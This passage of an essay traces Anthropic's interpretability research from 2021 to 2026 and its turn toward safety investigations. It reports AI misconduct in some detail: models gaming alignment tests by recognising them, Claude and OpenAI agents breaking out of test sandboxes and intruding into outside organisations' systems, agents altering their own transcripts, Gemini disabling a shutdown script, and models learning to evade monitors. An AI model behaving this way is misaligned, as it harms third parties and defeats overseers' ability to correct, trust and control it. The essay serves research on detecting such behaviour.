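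A better test would use neurons and features to explain the same behaviors in the same model, keep the explanations equally long, and compare how well each predicts the effects of new interventions. The result would have mattered more to Anthropic's plans in 2023. By late 2026, the team had moved away from trying to fully decompose models. Lindsey explains that this was partly because current safety work needed the team's help.

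## 2025 to 2026: Safety investigations and the change of aim

Since 2021, the team had tried to explain models first and expected safety uses to follow. From 2025, its researchers increasingly started from a particular problem with a particular model.

### Finding a planted flaw

The first investigation was a March 2025 exercise in which a red team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a flaw and several blue teams tried to find it. Amodei reports in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that multiple blue teams succeeded and that some of them made good use of interpretability tools.

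Planting the flaw gave the exercise a known answer, which made discoveries easier to score than they had been with dictionary learning. But it may also have made the task too easy. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that the red team had fine-tuned a hidden goal into the model and the blue teams received a dataset containing a few obviously suspicious training documents, so some of the solutions amounted to an elaborate text search. If a model picked up a goal by accident, its training data might not contain such documents.

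Later results support this caveat. In the automated audits that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran in 2026, access to the fake training documents made far more difference than reading activations did.

### Amodei's goal for 2027

In the same April 2025 essay, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the company's goal that interpretability would "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compared the tool he had in mind to an MRI scan. It would very likely find a wide range of problems, such as tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that jailbreaks could exploit. Developers would scan a model, change its training and scan it again, much as a doctor checks whether a treatment is working. He expected such scans to become a key part of how Anthropic tests and releases its most capable models.

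Amodei said he would bet strongly on interpretability reaching this point within 5 to 10 years. The company's goal was more urgent because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

The goal was to detect problems, which doesn't require a full explanation of the model. Still, Amodei expected detection to come from the existing research program. He believed that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, and the team had found only a small fraction of them. He also thought a model had millions of circuits, and he expected researchers to automate the search for them.

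It is hard to say what would meet the goal, because researchers can't tell whether a tool detects most of a model's problems without knowing how many problems the model has. They can count only the flaws they planted and those found in other ways.

### A misalignment score of zero

In September 2025, the team helped with a problem that nobody had deliberately created. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior unexpectedly fell to 0%. According to Nanda and colleagues, this happened because the model had become much better at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. The score no longer showed how the model would behave in a situation it thought was real.

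More realistic tests would be the obvious remedy, but they are difficult to write, partly because a model can recognize text written by another language model. Lindsey's team changed the model's activations instead. A simple way to build a steering vector is to run the model on two prompts, one that looks like a test and one that looks like real use, and subtract the activations:

v = h(test) − h(real use)

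During the alignment tests, researchers then subtract a multiple of this vector from each activation h:

h′ = h − αv

The number α sets the strength of the change. Sonnet 4.5 behaved badly about 8% of the time when its awareness of testing was reduced in this way.

The best steering vector came from a single pair of prompts, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better. In 2024, Nanda and colleagues would have expected autoencoders to make it easier to steer against such an abstract concept. They also stress that steering was highly effective even though the researchers had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside Sonnet.

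The vector behind the 8% figure might have contained concepts related to bad behavior, in which case steering would have caused the misbehavior instead of revealing it. Nanda and colleagues doubt that this happened but say that researchers have to check for it. The J-lens experiment of 2026 offers some reassurance, because blackmail also became more common when Gurnee and colleagues removed directions for words such as "fake", and removing those directions seems unlikely to add a bad intention.

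The choice of vector could also bias the result. Many vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading to any blackmail. If researchers had picked the vector that produced the most misbehavior, the rate would have meant little. They needed to choose vectors by how well each one suppressed awareness of testing, and measure misbehavior afterward. Even then, the rate applies to contrived scenarios and doesn't predict how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use.

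### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations.

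Anthropic had found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts of runs with internet access, which included a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, as *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

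In all four cases, the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* counts seven runs and four models: an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed a failure of operational security and two faults in the models. One was a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, which investigators can see in a model's behavior. The other was motivated reasoning, which is harder to establish from a transcript. A model that writes that a target is simulated may believe it, or may be using the claim to justify continuing.

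According to noze, Anthropic combined several kinds of evidence for the September assessment. Its researchers resampled the transcripts, letting a model continue again from an earlier point to see whether it acted the same way. They also probed the models outside the original context and analyzed their activations.

In another case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, so misconfiguration did not excuse the model's behavior. The model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations.

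The investigation at OpenAI, by contrast, relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts. Two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days there after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR could not query the main model involved. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 51-page report and found no mention of activations or interpretability.

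The transcripts were also imperfect evidence. METR found that the agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts and had succeeded, on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Henry sees this as a reason to examine what a model computes as well as what it writes. The argument is sound, but it favors monitoring a model while it runs, because feeding an altered transcript back into a model produces the activations for the altered text.

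The incidents also show that methods simpler than interpretability can do a lot. OpenAI says that its system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. Anthropic found its own incidents by searching text. Its researchers used interpretability to help explain behavior they had already found.

### The December 2026 update

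On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced the team's new priorities, though he wrote that they had been shifting for a year. Work on a full account of models' mechanisms had been a long-term agenda. The team now favors research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey gives several reasons:

- **Current safety work needs interpretability.** Anthropic wants to understand misaligned behavior when it occurs, catch it during training and deployment, and anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment.
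- **Written reasoning may become less informative.** Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.
- **Real incidents need explaining.** Investigators often want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which parts of its context drove the decision.
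- **Some methods have worked better than others.** A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into words is proving tractable.

The first three reasons would apply even if the search for a complete account had been going well, because a company that needs to explain an incident can't wait years for a better theory. The last reason is about the research itself, and the low success rate of attribution graphs in 2025 supports it.

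AISI shares Anthropic's worry about written reasoning. Its *Technical primer* (2026), published a day earlier, warns that some of the most useful ways of monitoring AI systems could degrade as AI develops. The team's main response is white-box monitoring, which inspects activations directly. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that turn activations into words.

Lindsey says these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense, which fits the mixed record of natural language autoencoders and the J-lens. Anthropic was therefore still well short of Amodei's goal a few weeks before 2027.

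Another objection to white-box monitoring, from Šekrst and Geld, is that hidden goals and unspoken beliefs are what researchers are least able to test for independently. If models put less of their reasoning into words, white-box monitors will become both more necessary and harder to verify.

The team still does basic science. Alongside monitoring and finding the causes of unwanted behavior, Lindsey lists research on model cognition and on generalization, which is how what a model learns in training carries over to new situations. The team now studies cognition at several levels of abstraction, so it can start without first breaking everything into features. It still tries to explain behavior by what happens inside the model, but a complete explanation is no longer its top priority.

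### DeepMind's earlier pivot

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier, on December 1, 2025. Nanda and colleagues wrote that they were giving up the goal of complete reverse engineering in favor of "pragmatic interpretability". They were disappointed with the progress of ambitious research, including their own. Larger dictionaries kept revealing new concepts, but the reconstruction error showed no sign of disappearing. Models also compensate when researchers disable a part, which makes the results hard to interpret. And AI systems increasingly act over many steps, making random choices and using outside tools, while most interpretability methods explain a single prediction.

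At the same time, models had begun to show behavior worth investigating directly, including awareness of tests and apparent scheming. Nanda and colleagues proposed that researchers choose a goal that matters for safety and measure progress toward it with a proxy task, which is a concrete problem on today's models. They also recommended trying the simplest methods first.

A study of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows that simple methods, such as reading a model's reasoning and changing its prompt, can help explain its behavior. While the model was solving a series of math problems, it received a warning that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the task or allowing the shutdown came first. When the researchers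 stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they never examined its activations. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

The two teams differ most in how they choose and run projects. DeepMind's researchers usually give an open-ended exploration about two weeks and then look for a proxy task to test their findings. Lindsey prefers to start with an interesting question or behavior and try many things until he finds an explanation. He finds objective tasks useful as a final check but is wary of focusing on them too early. The Sonnet 4.5 work began when his team wondered what would happen if they steered the model toward believing it was in real use. Another project began with the question "What is the Assistant?"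 and went on for a month or two without a clear goal. The researchers eventually found a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to its assistant persona, which suggested testing whether holding the model to that direction makes it harder to jailbreak.

Nanda and colleagues think this looser approach works for Lindsey's team partly because the team is among the first to study each new Claude model and can see private training data, so it is likely to find something interesting wherever it looks. They don't expect most researchers to have these advantages.

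The teams' stated time frames also differ. DeepMind's team wants its work to be useful within about 10 years, and gives extra weight to the next two to five. Anthropic's team set itself a limit of 6 to 18 months, although its basic research may take longer.

### Was a full explanation ever possible?

Some critics think the original aim was always a mistake. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that AI models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, and that scientists don't understand such systems by tracing every part. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might take up a kilobyte, a billion times less. If such a short explanation were accurate, they argue, developers could probably replace the model with something far simpler. A short explanation has to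 leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

They also point to earlier disappointing results. A 2020 study found that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly matter to a model, barely changed when researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random values. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished on a different dataset. DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla performed one task, but the parts they identified worked less well after a slight change in the task's format.

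The record is more mixed than the article suggests. Saliency maps aren't designed to find a model's mechanisms, and the article doesn't discuss the attribution graphs that Anthropic had published two months earlier. Researchers also don't have to hold a whole explanation in mind at once. They could look up the part they need, as with the operating system in Olah's comparison.

A comment published with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) answers this last point. To be certain about even one question, a researcher has to rule out any hidden structure elsewhere in the model that would change the answer, which again requires the full explanation. The commenter asks what makes the work more ambitious than the pragmatic kind if researchers settle for less than certainty. The objection applies directly to the team's hope in 2022 of showing that a harmful mechanism is absent. The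 one-layer study of August 2026 adds to the doubt, because an account of most of the useful connections would have been larger than the model.

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend starting with patterns of activity across many neurons and using them to monitor and change a model's behavior. Using a vector to correct the tests of Sonnet 4.5 was similar to this approach, which gives their recommendation some support.

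### The case for continuing

Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI and was giving a personal view, accepts that fully understanding a model might be impossible but thinks the possible benefit justifies trying. He compares studying a model's behavior to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and interpretability to using a proper debugger, which can reveal at once that several of the programmer's assumptions were wrong. He also expects future AI to differ greatly from current models, and thinks developers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working.

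Gao thinks the field can measure its progress. One test, which Bricken and colleagues had judged too resource-intensive in 2023, replaces a model's activations with predictions based on written explanations. He says every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now.

Gao's main evidence is a comparison of two circuits. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behavior with more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total, and their explanation left out MLP layers. Gao's team can now explain behaviors of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. However, the newer circuits come from models trained from scratch to have few connections. By 2024, Anthropic had abandoned its own attempts to build more readable models, and Gao doesn't expect his team's approach to scale to the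 most advanced ones. In the nearer term, he hopes for a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model from 2018, because it might teach researchers how to interpret a larger model.

### What a short horizon can miss

Monitors have a weakness that better engineering may not fix. If developers train a model until a monitor stops raising alarms, the model may learn to represent the same plans in a form the monitor can't read, instead of learning to behave well. A commenter on Gao's post argues that this limits how useful any pragmatic method can become. A deeper explanation of the model might let developers find and correct the cause of a problem without training against the monitor. It would also be harder for the model to evade, though nobody has shown this for a large model.

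A horizon of 6 to 18 months also favors problems that current models have. Researchers can study awareness of tests because Sonnet 4.5 showed it, but they can't yet study a kind of deception that would appear only in much more capable systems. Methods developed for today's incidents may not work on those systems. One commenter on the DeepMind post doubted that anyone could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work, and worried that researchers who must justify each project by its impact will miss similar discoveries.

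Nanda and colleagues concede that this might be true and say members of their own team disagree about it. They want some of the field to continue ambitious research, and argue only that the next researcher to choose a direction should probably choose pragmatic work. That argument depends on what other researchers are doing. When they made it, Anthropic's attribution graphs were still one of the leading attempts at a fuller explanation. A year later, Anthropic's team had also changed direction, which weakens the case for the next researcher to do the same.

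## What carried over, and how the team held together

By the end of 2026, the team had changed its unit of analysis and its method several times, but it still used much of the mathematics from its first long paper. Olah returned to that paper in "Revisiting A Mathematical Framework with the Language of Features", part of Anthropic's July 2025 notes. In 2021, the team had no way to extract features, so it often described attention heads by the eigenvalues of products of their matrices. Olah rewrote these descriptions in terms of features.

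### Copying, before and after features

To find heads that copy, Elhage and colleagues used the table UOVE, which gives the effect of attending to one token on the score of another as the next token. An eigenvalue of this table is positive when some mixture of tokens raises the scores of that same mixture, so copying heads tend to have positive eigenvalues. They warned that the reverse doesn't always hold. Three invented heads with a vocabulary of two tokens show why:

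| Head | Attending to "cat" changes the scores of "cat" and "rug" by | Attending to "rug" changes them by | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | +2 and +0.5 | +0.5 and +2 | 2.5 and 1.5 |
| Swapping | 0 and +2 | +2 and 0 | 2 and −2 |
| Misleading | +4 and +3 | −2 and −1 | 2 and 1 |

The misleading head has only positive eigenvalues, although attending to "rug" lowers the score of "rug".

Olah's version uses individual features instead. If X is a feature that detects some property, say(X) is a feature that makes the model produce output with that property. A copying head turns X into say(X). If d is the direction of X and s is the direction of say(Y), then s · OVd roughly measures how strongly the head turns X into say(Y). In a copying head, this value should be large when X and Y are the same and small otherwise.

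The 2021 table is a special case of the feature version. In a small model, each token's embedding works roughly like an early feature for that token, and the matching row of the output matrix works like its "say" feature. The feature version also covers heads that copy something other than a token. In slightly larger models, Elhage's team often saw heads that copied a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, but wasn't sure how to fit them into its definition of copying.

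Induction heads need one more kind of feature, prev(X), which is active when the preceding token had property X. A previous-token head turns X into prev(X). The induction head then compares X at the current token with prev(Y) at earlier ones:

score(i, j) = Σ f(i) × g(j) × (d · QᵀKp)

Here f(i) is the strength of X at the current position i, g(j) is the strength of prev(Y) at an earlier position j, and p is the direction of prev(Y). The sum covers every pair of X and Y. For an induction head, the product in brackets should be large only when X and Y are the same.

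In the earlier example "cat rug sun cat", suppose the last token activates the "cat" feature with strength 2, and the stream at "rug" contains prev(cat) with strength 1.5. If the product for this pair is 1, the score for "rug" is 2 × 1.5 × 1 = 3. The stream at "sun" contains prev(rug) instead, so its score is close to zero. In 2021, the team had no directions for features like prev(cat). It multiplied the induction head's QᵀK by the OV matrix of the previous-token head, which writes these features, and checked the eigenvalues of the result.

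The same formula covers longer matches, which Scherlis had found to matter in 2022. If the token before the current one was Y, the head can attend to a position that has Y two tokens before it.

Olah's note restates old results in new terms and reports no new measurements. Kamath and colleagues reported new measurements the same month, when they traced the "Aunt Sally" prediction in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used eigenvalues as well as features, so the team had kept its older test and added to it.

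### An equation that was waiting for its units

An appendix to the 2021 paper comes even closer to the attribution graphs of 2025. The function inside an MLP layer isn't linear, but everything that reaches a neuron before that function is. In a one-layer model with frozen attention patterns, the input to neuron k at position i is

input = wₖ · E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ (wₖ · Oʰ Vʰ E tⱼ)

where wₖ is the list of weights with which the neuron reads the stream. The first term is the contribution of the current token, and the others come from earlier tokens through the attention heads. The neuron's effect on the output scores is linear too. The team could therefore have connected a readable neuron to the tokens before and after it, but it had found few readable neurons.

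Transcoders supplied the missing units. Replace the neuron's weights with the detecting direction eₖ of a feature, and replace each embedding with what the earlier features write, which is the sum of their strengths fₛ times their directions dₛ. With one attention layer in between, and leaving out error terms, the equation becomes

input = Σₛ fₛ(i) (eₖ · dₛ) + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ Σₛ fₛ(j) (eₖ · Oʰ Vʰ dₛ)

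Each term is an arrow in an attribution graph, or part of one. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the 2021 paper had already discussed essentially the same way of handling MLP layers. Researchers outside Anthropic took the same approach in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), which presents its method as an extension of the 2021 analysis. The method needs only one forward and one backward pass through the model to find and evaluate a circuit.

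### An inventory of the 2021 tools

| Tool in 2021 | Later use | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| The residual stream as a sum | Transcoders, steering, the J-lens | Directions in the stream became the main unit of analysis |
| Virtual weights | Arrows in attribution graphs | They connect features instead of layers |
| Frozen attention patterns | Attribution graphs | Very little |
| QK circuits | Attention tracing | Pairs of features replaced pairs of tokens |
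| Models with one or two layers | Dictionary learning in 2023, interference weights in 2026 | The models now had MLP layers |
| Removing parts of a model | Steering and swapping features | Researchers also add and exchange parts |

The team returned to virtual weights on a small scale in August 2026, when Turner, Wu and Batson published their one-layer study on the Transformer Circuits Thread. Their model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, 1,024 positions and a residual stream of 256 numbers. It has no normalization, so every path through it is a fixed product of matrices. They multiplied these matrices together to eliminate the residual stream and leave only direct connections. The table from inputs to output scores alone has (4,096 + 1,024) × 4,096 entries, or about 21 million. They followed the 2021 procedure and added transcoder features for the MLP layer.

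The QK circuit has since been useful for safety questions. In Anthropic's November 2025 notes, Goel and colleagues used it to find out why Haiku gives wrong answers to users who say they mean harm.

Another technique from 2021 separates paths through a model by length. Elhage's team ran a model several times with its attention patterns frozen. In the first run, the team saved each head's output but passed on zeros in its place, which left only the direct path from the embedding to the output. In the next run, the team added the saved outputs back in, so information could pass through one head. Each further run allowed one more head. In Anthropic's April 2024 notes, Olah explained why this works and how a variant could isolate an ablation's effects a given number of steps later. Ameisen's team also sorted paths by length to measure how many steps a reader of an attribution graph has to follow.

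The team improved the controls in its intervention experiments. When removing a feature hurts a model, researchers need a control because any other change of that size might have hurt it as much. In the April 2024 notes, Lindsey described a test on a four-layer transformer. He set features to zero or doubled them, and compared the rise in the model's loss with the effect of random changes. He considered random directions a weak control because they may fall in a part of the stream that the model hardly uses, so he added stronger controls. The preliminary results suggested that features influence the model considerably more than chance would predict.

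The newest methods use less of the old mathematics. A natural language autoencoder takes an activation as a whole, with no virtual weights or QK circuits. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still checked by intervention, reusing the carrot poem from 2025. They took the description of Claude Opus 4.6's activation at the first line break and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They turned the edit into a steering vector. When they applied it strongly enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though steering succeeded only about half the time and some of the lines were odd.

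The team also kept building software for looking inside models. Its main tool in 2021, Garcon, gave researchers access to the activations and weights of models of any size, and an internal website let them edit a text and watch the activations change. The 2025 graphs and the 2026 autoencoders both came with interactive interfaces. The team had argued in 2021 that without such displays, researchers have to rely on summary statistics, which are too crude for something as complicated as a neural network.

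### Who signed the papers

The ideas lasted longer than the group of people who wrote them up. The lists of authors overlap as follows:

| Paper | Authors | Also on the 2021 paper | Also on the March 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues, December 2021 | 25 | | 4 |
| Ameisen and colleagues, March 2025 | 27 | 4 | |
| Kamath and colleagues, July 2025 | 11 | 2 | 8 |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, May 2026 | 20 | 0 | 5 |

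Chris Olah, Tom Henighan, Tom Conerly and Andy Jones are on both the 2021 and March 2025 author lists. Olah and Conerly are also on the July 2025 list. Emmanuel Ameisen, Joshua Batson, Jack Lindsey, Adam Pearce and Sam Zimmerman are on all three lists from 2025 and 2026. Fifteen of the 20 authors on the May 2026 list are on none of the earlier three.

Author lists don't show exactly who was on the team. The 2021 list is especially broad, including people who trained Anthropic's models, ran its computing cluster or commented on drafts. In the 2025 paper, teams that did such work appear in the acknowledgments, so much of the apparent turnover may come from a change in who counts as an author. Researchers missing from a list may also have been working on another project rather than have left.

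The 2021 paper's statement of contributions credits the framework mainly to Nelson Elhage, Catherine Olsson, Neel Nanda and Olah. Of these four, only Olah is on the March 2025 list. Henighan, Jones and Conerly also carried over, but their parts in 2021 were smaller or different. Henighan helped run the cluster and build the training infrastructure, Jones contributed ideas, and Conerly gave feedback on the explanations. None of the March 2025 paper's eight core contributors was an author in 2021.

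The team's members didn't all change at once. Trenton Bricken and Adly Templeton, who led the dictionary-learning papers of 2023 and 2024, are on the March 2025 author list with the people who led the work on attribution graphs. New researchers therefore had colleagues who had used the previous method.

The contact author also changed between papers, from Olah in 2021 to Batson in March 2025, Lindsey in July 2025 and Subhash Kantamneni in May 2026. A contact author doesn't necessarily lead a team, but there is other evidence that Olah shared the leadership. When Batson presented Lindsey and colleagues' case studies at Stanford, the host introduced him as head of the team's circuits effort.

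### Hiring from outside, including critics

In the April 2024 notes, Olah and four colleagues counted 17 people on the team. They estimated that the whole field had perhaps 50 full-time positions, which would give Anthropic about a third. The team had hired ten people in 2023. If all ten stayed, they made up more than half of the 17.

Some of the recruits had already worked on the team's problems elsewhere. Hoagy Cunningham led a 2023 study that found readable features with sparse autoencoders at about the same time as Anthropic did, and by April 2024 he was writing for the team's notes. The April 2024 issue also reviewed research by Samuel Marks and others on circuits made of features, and Marks is the last author of the May 2026 paper. In 2025, Kantamneni led a study that found dictionary features didn't consistently beat simple probes. A year later, he was one of three lead authors on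 the method that turns activations into text.

Hiring such people gave the team direct knowledge of other methods and their weaknesses. It probably made changing methods easier, although no source shows that any decision depended on a particular recruit.

The team also wanted people with no background in interpretability. In Anthropic's April 2025 notes, Zimmerman advised experienced engineers to study the fundamentals of machine learning and get used to the uncertainty of basic research. He advised academic researchers to practice working in large shared codebases, for example by fixing bugs in open-source projects. Batson trained in pure mathematics and had worked on computational microscopy. This mix of backgrounds suited dictionary learning, which required both a theory of features and the engineering to split an autoencoder across chips.

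People moved in the other direction too. Nanda was at Google DeepMind by January 2025, according to the affiliations in the survey by Sharkey and colleagues. Callum McDougall, a co-author of the March 2025 paper, also signed DeepMind's announcement that December. Some exchange continued afterward. When Anthropic published a note on features active on a large share of tokens, Nanda pointed out related research, and the team added it.

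### What kept the team going

Olah is an obvious part of the explanation. He led the 2021 project, developed its basic ideas, discovered induction heads and wrote the first draft of the paper. He had brought the aim with him from OpenAI, which suggests that it depended more on him than on his employer. His influence explains the early continuity better than the later continuity, because other people were leading major projects by 2025.

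Anthropic's support mattered throughout. Interpretability was among the purposes of its 2021 funding round, and the team could study models whose internals outsiders couldn't access. For the March 2025 paper, Anthropic's training teams supplied both models studied, and the largest transcoder for Haiku was trained on about 16 billion tokens. Few academic groups could have paid for work on this scale. But funding doesn't explain why the team was willing to drop its methods, since a rich laboratory can also keep paying for a method that has stopped working.

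Informal publishing may have made it easier for the team to drop ideas, because a researcher could report a half-finished one without having to defend it as a paper. Anthropic's May 2023 notes already included developing ideas and minor points that would probably never become papers. The team opens its October 2026 notes in much the same way, and asks readers to treat the contents as if a colleague had shared them for a few minutes at a lab meeting.

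The notes contain failures as well as ideas. In April 2025, Brian Chen and Lindsey described a prompt that spelled out "B O M B" and asked Haiku how to make one. Haiku refused, but the attribution graph gave little weight to the word "make". They changed the word to "detect", which made the question harmless, and Haiku still refused, adding that it doesn't give advice about creating explosives. They had used the graph to find a real flaw in the model's behavior, but they couldn't explain the flaw with it, largely because error terms fed into the features for harmful requests.

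Small trials also helped the team decide how to use its computing power. Before training the large dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, it tried many training settings on models with one or four layers. As a rule, it welcomed a change that consistently lowered the loss by at least 1%, or one that simplified training at about the same loss. The team didn't take some other ideas beyond small trials. In April 2024, Olah and three colleagues proposed training dictionaries on how features affect the output as well as on the activations. In a quick test on a one-layer model, the features looked about as good as the usual ones. The team put the idea aside for some months and invited others to try it.

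But results from small trials don't always hold at larger scale. The April 2024 notes report that fewer than 1% of features were dead under the new training setup, and that it had worked with dictionaries of up to a few million features. A month later, many features in the larger dictionaries for Sonnet turned out to be dead. The trials had still saved effort by ruling out worse settings.

The team also published the obstacles it met, and later work often addressed them, which is the clearest sign that publishing them was useful. MLP layers, the main gap in the 2021 paper, became the team's next subject. In March 2025, Ameisen's team wrote that finding the right way to trace attention was one of the most important directions for future work, and Kamath and colleagues published a method four months later. Studies of interference weights and unfaithful transcoders followed. However, the lists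 of obstacles were long, so some overlap with later projects was almost certain. The problem of inactive features still had no general solution.

Henighan described the attitude behind much of this in an April 2024 note on caloric, the weightless fluid that scientists once believed to be heat. The theory was wrong, but Sadi Carnot used it in 1824 to work out principles of heat engines that are still valid. Henighan thought the superposition hypothesis might well be disproved too, but could still lead to useful results first. This attitude makes it easier to replace a theory, though it can also lead people to keep one too long, since almost any theory may turn out to be useful for something.

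### Flexible methods and a fixed aim

The team may have changed methods so easily because it didn't have to reconsider its aim. From 2021, it wanted to explain a model as a set of readable parts and the connections between them. When a method failed, the team only had to decide which parts to try next. Ameisen and colleagues summarize reverse engineering in four steps: split the model into components, describe them, work out how they interact, and validate the result. Dictionary learning, transcoders, and the earlier work on attention heads all fit this plan. On this reading, the team was flexible about everything except its most important decision, the aim itself, which stayed fixed until 2026.

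The August 2026 study provides some support for this. Turner, Wu and Batson found a huge number of helpful connections and suggested better features in response, although the number could also mean that no short account exists. The published obstacles have a similar bias because most were obstacles to a full explanation. Removing them would bring the team closer to one without showing whether it was worth the effort.

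The timing fits this reading less well. Lindsey dates the shift in priorities to the year before the announcement, and the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already put a practical problem first, so whatever held the team to its original aim had weakened well before December 2026. The team's methods had also kept improving until 2025, and during that time a stuck team would have behaved the same way as a sensibly patient one.

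One surviving team isn't enough evidence to show which explanation is right. That would require comparing it with similar groups that broke up or kept using a failing method for too long. DeepMind's interpretability team, which announced its own change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, is only a partial comparison because it also survived and had a large company behind it. Two of its members had also co-authored work with Anthropic, so the two teams didn't reach their similar conclusions independently.
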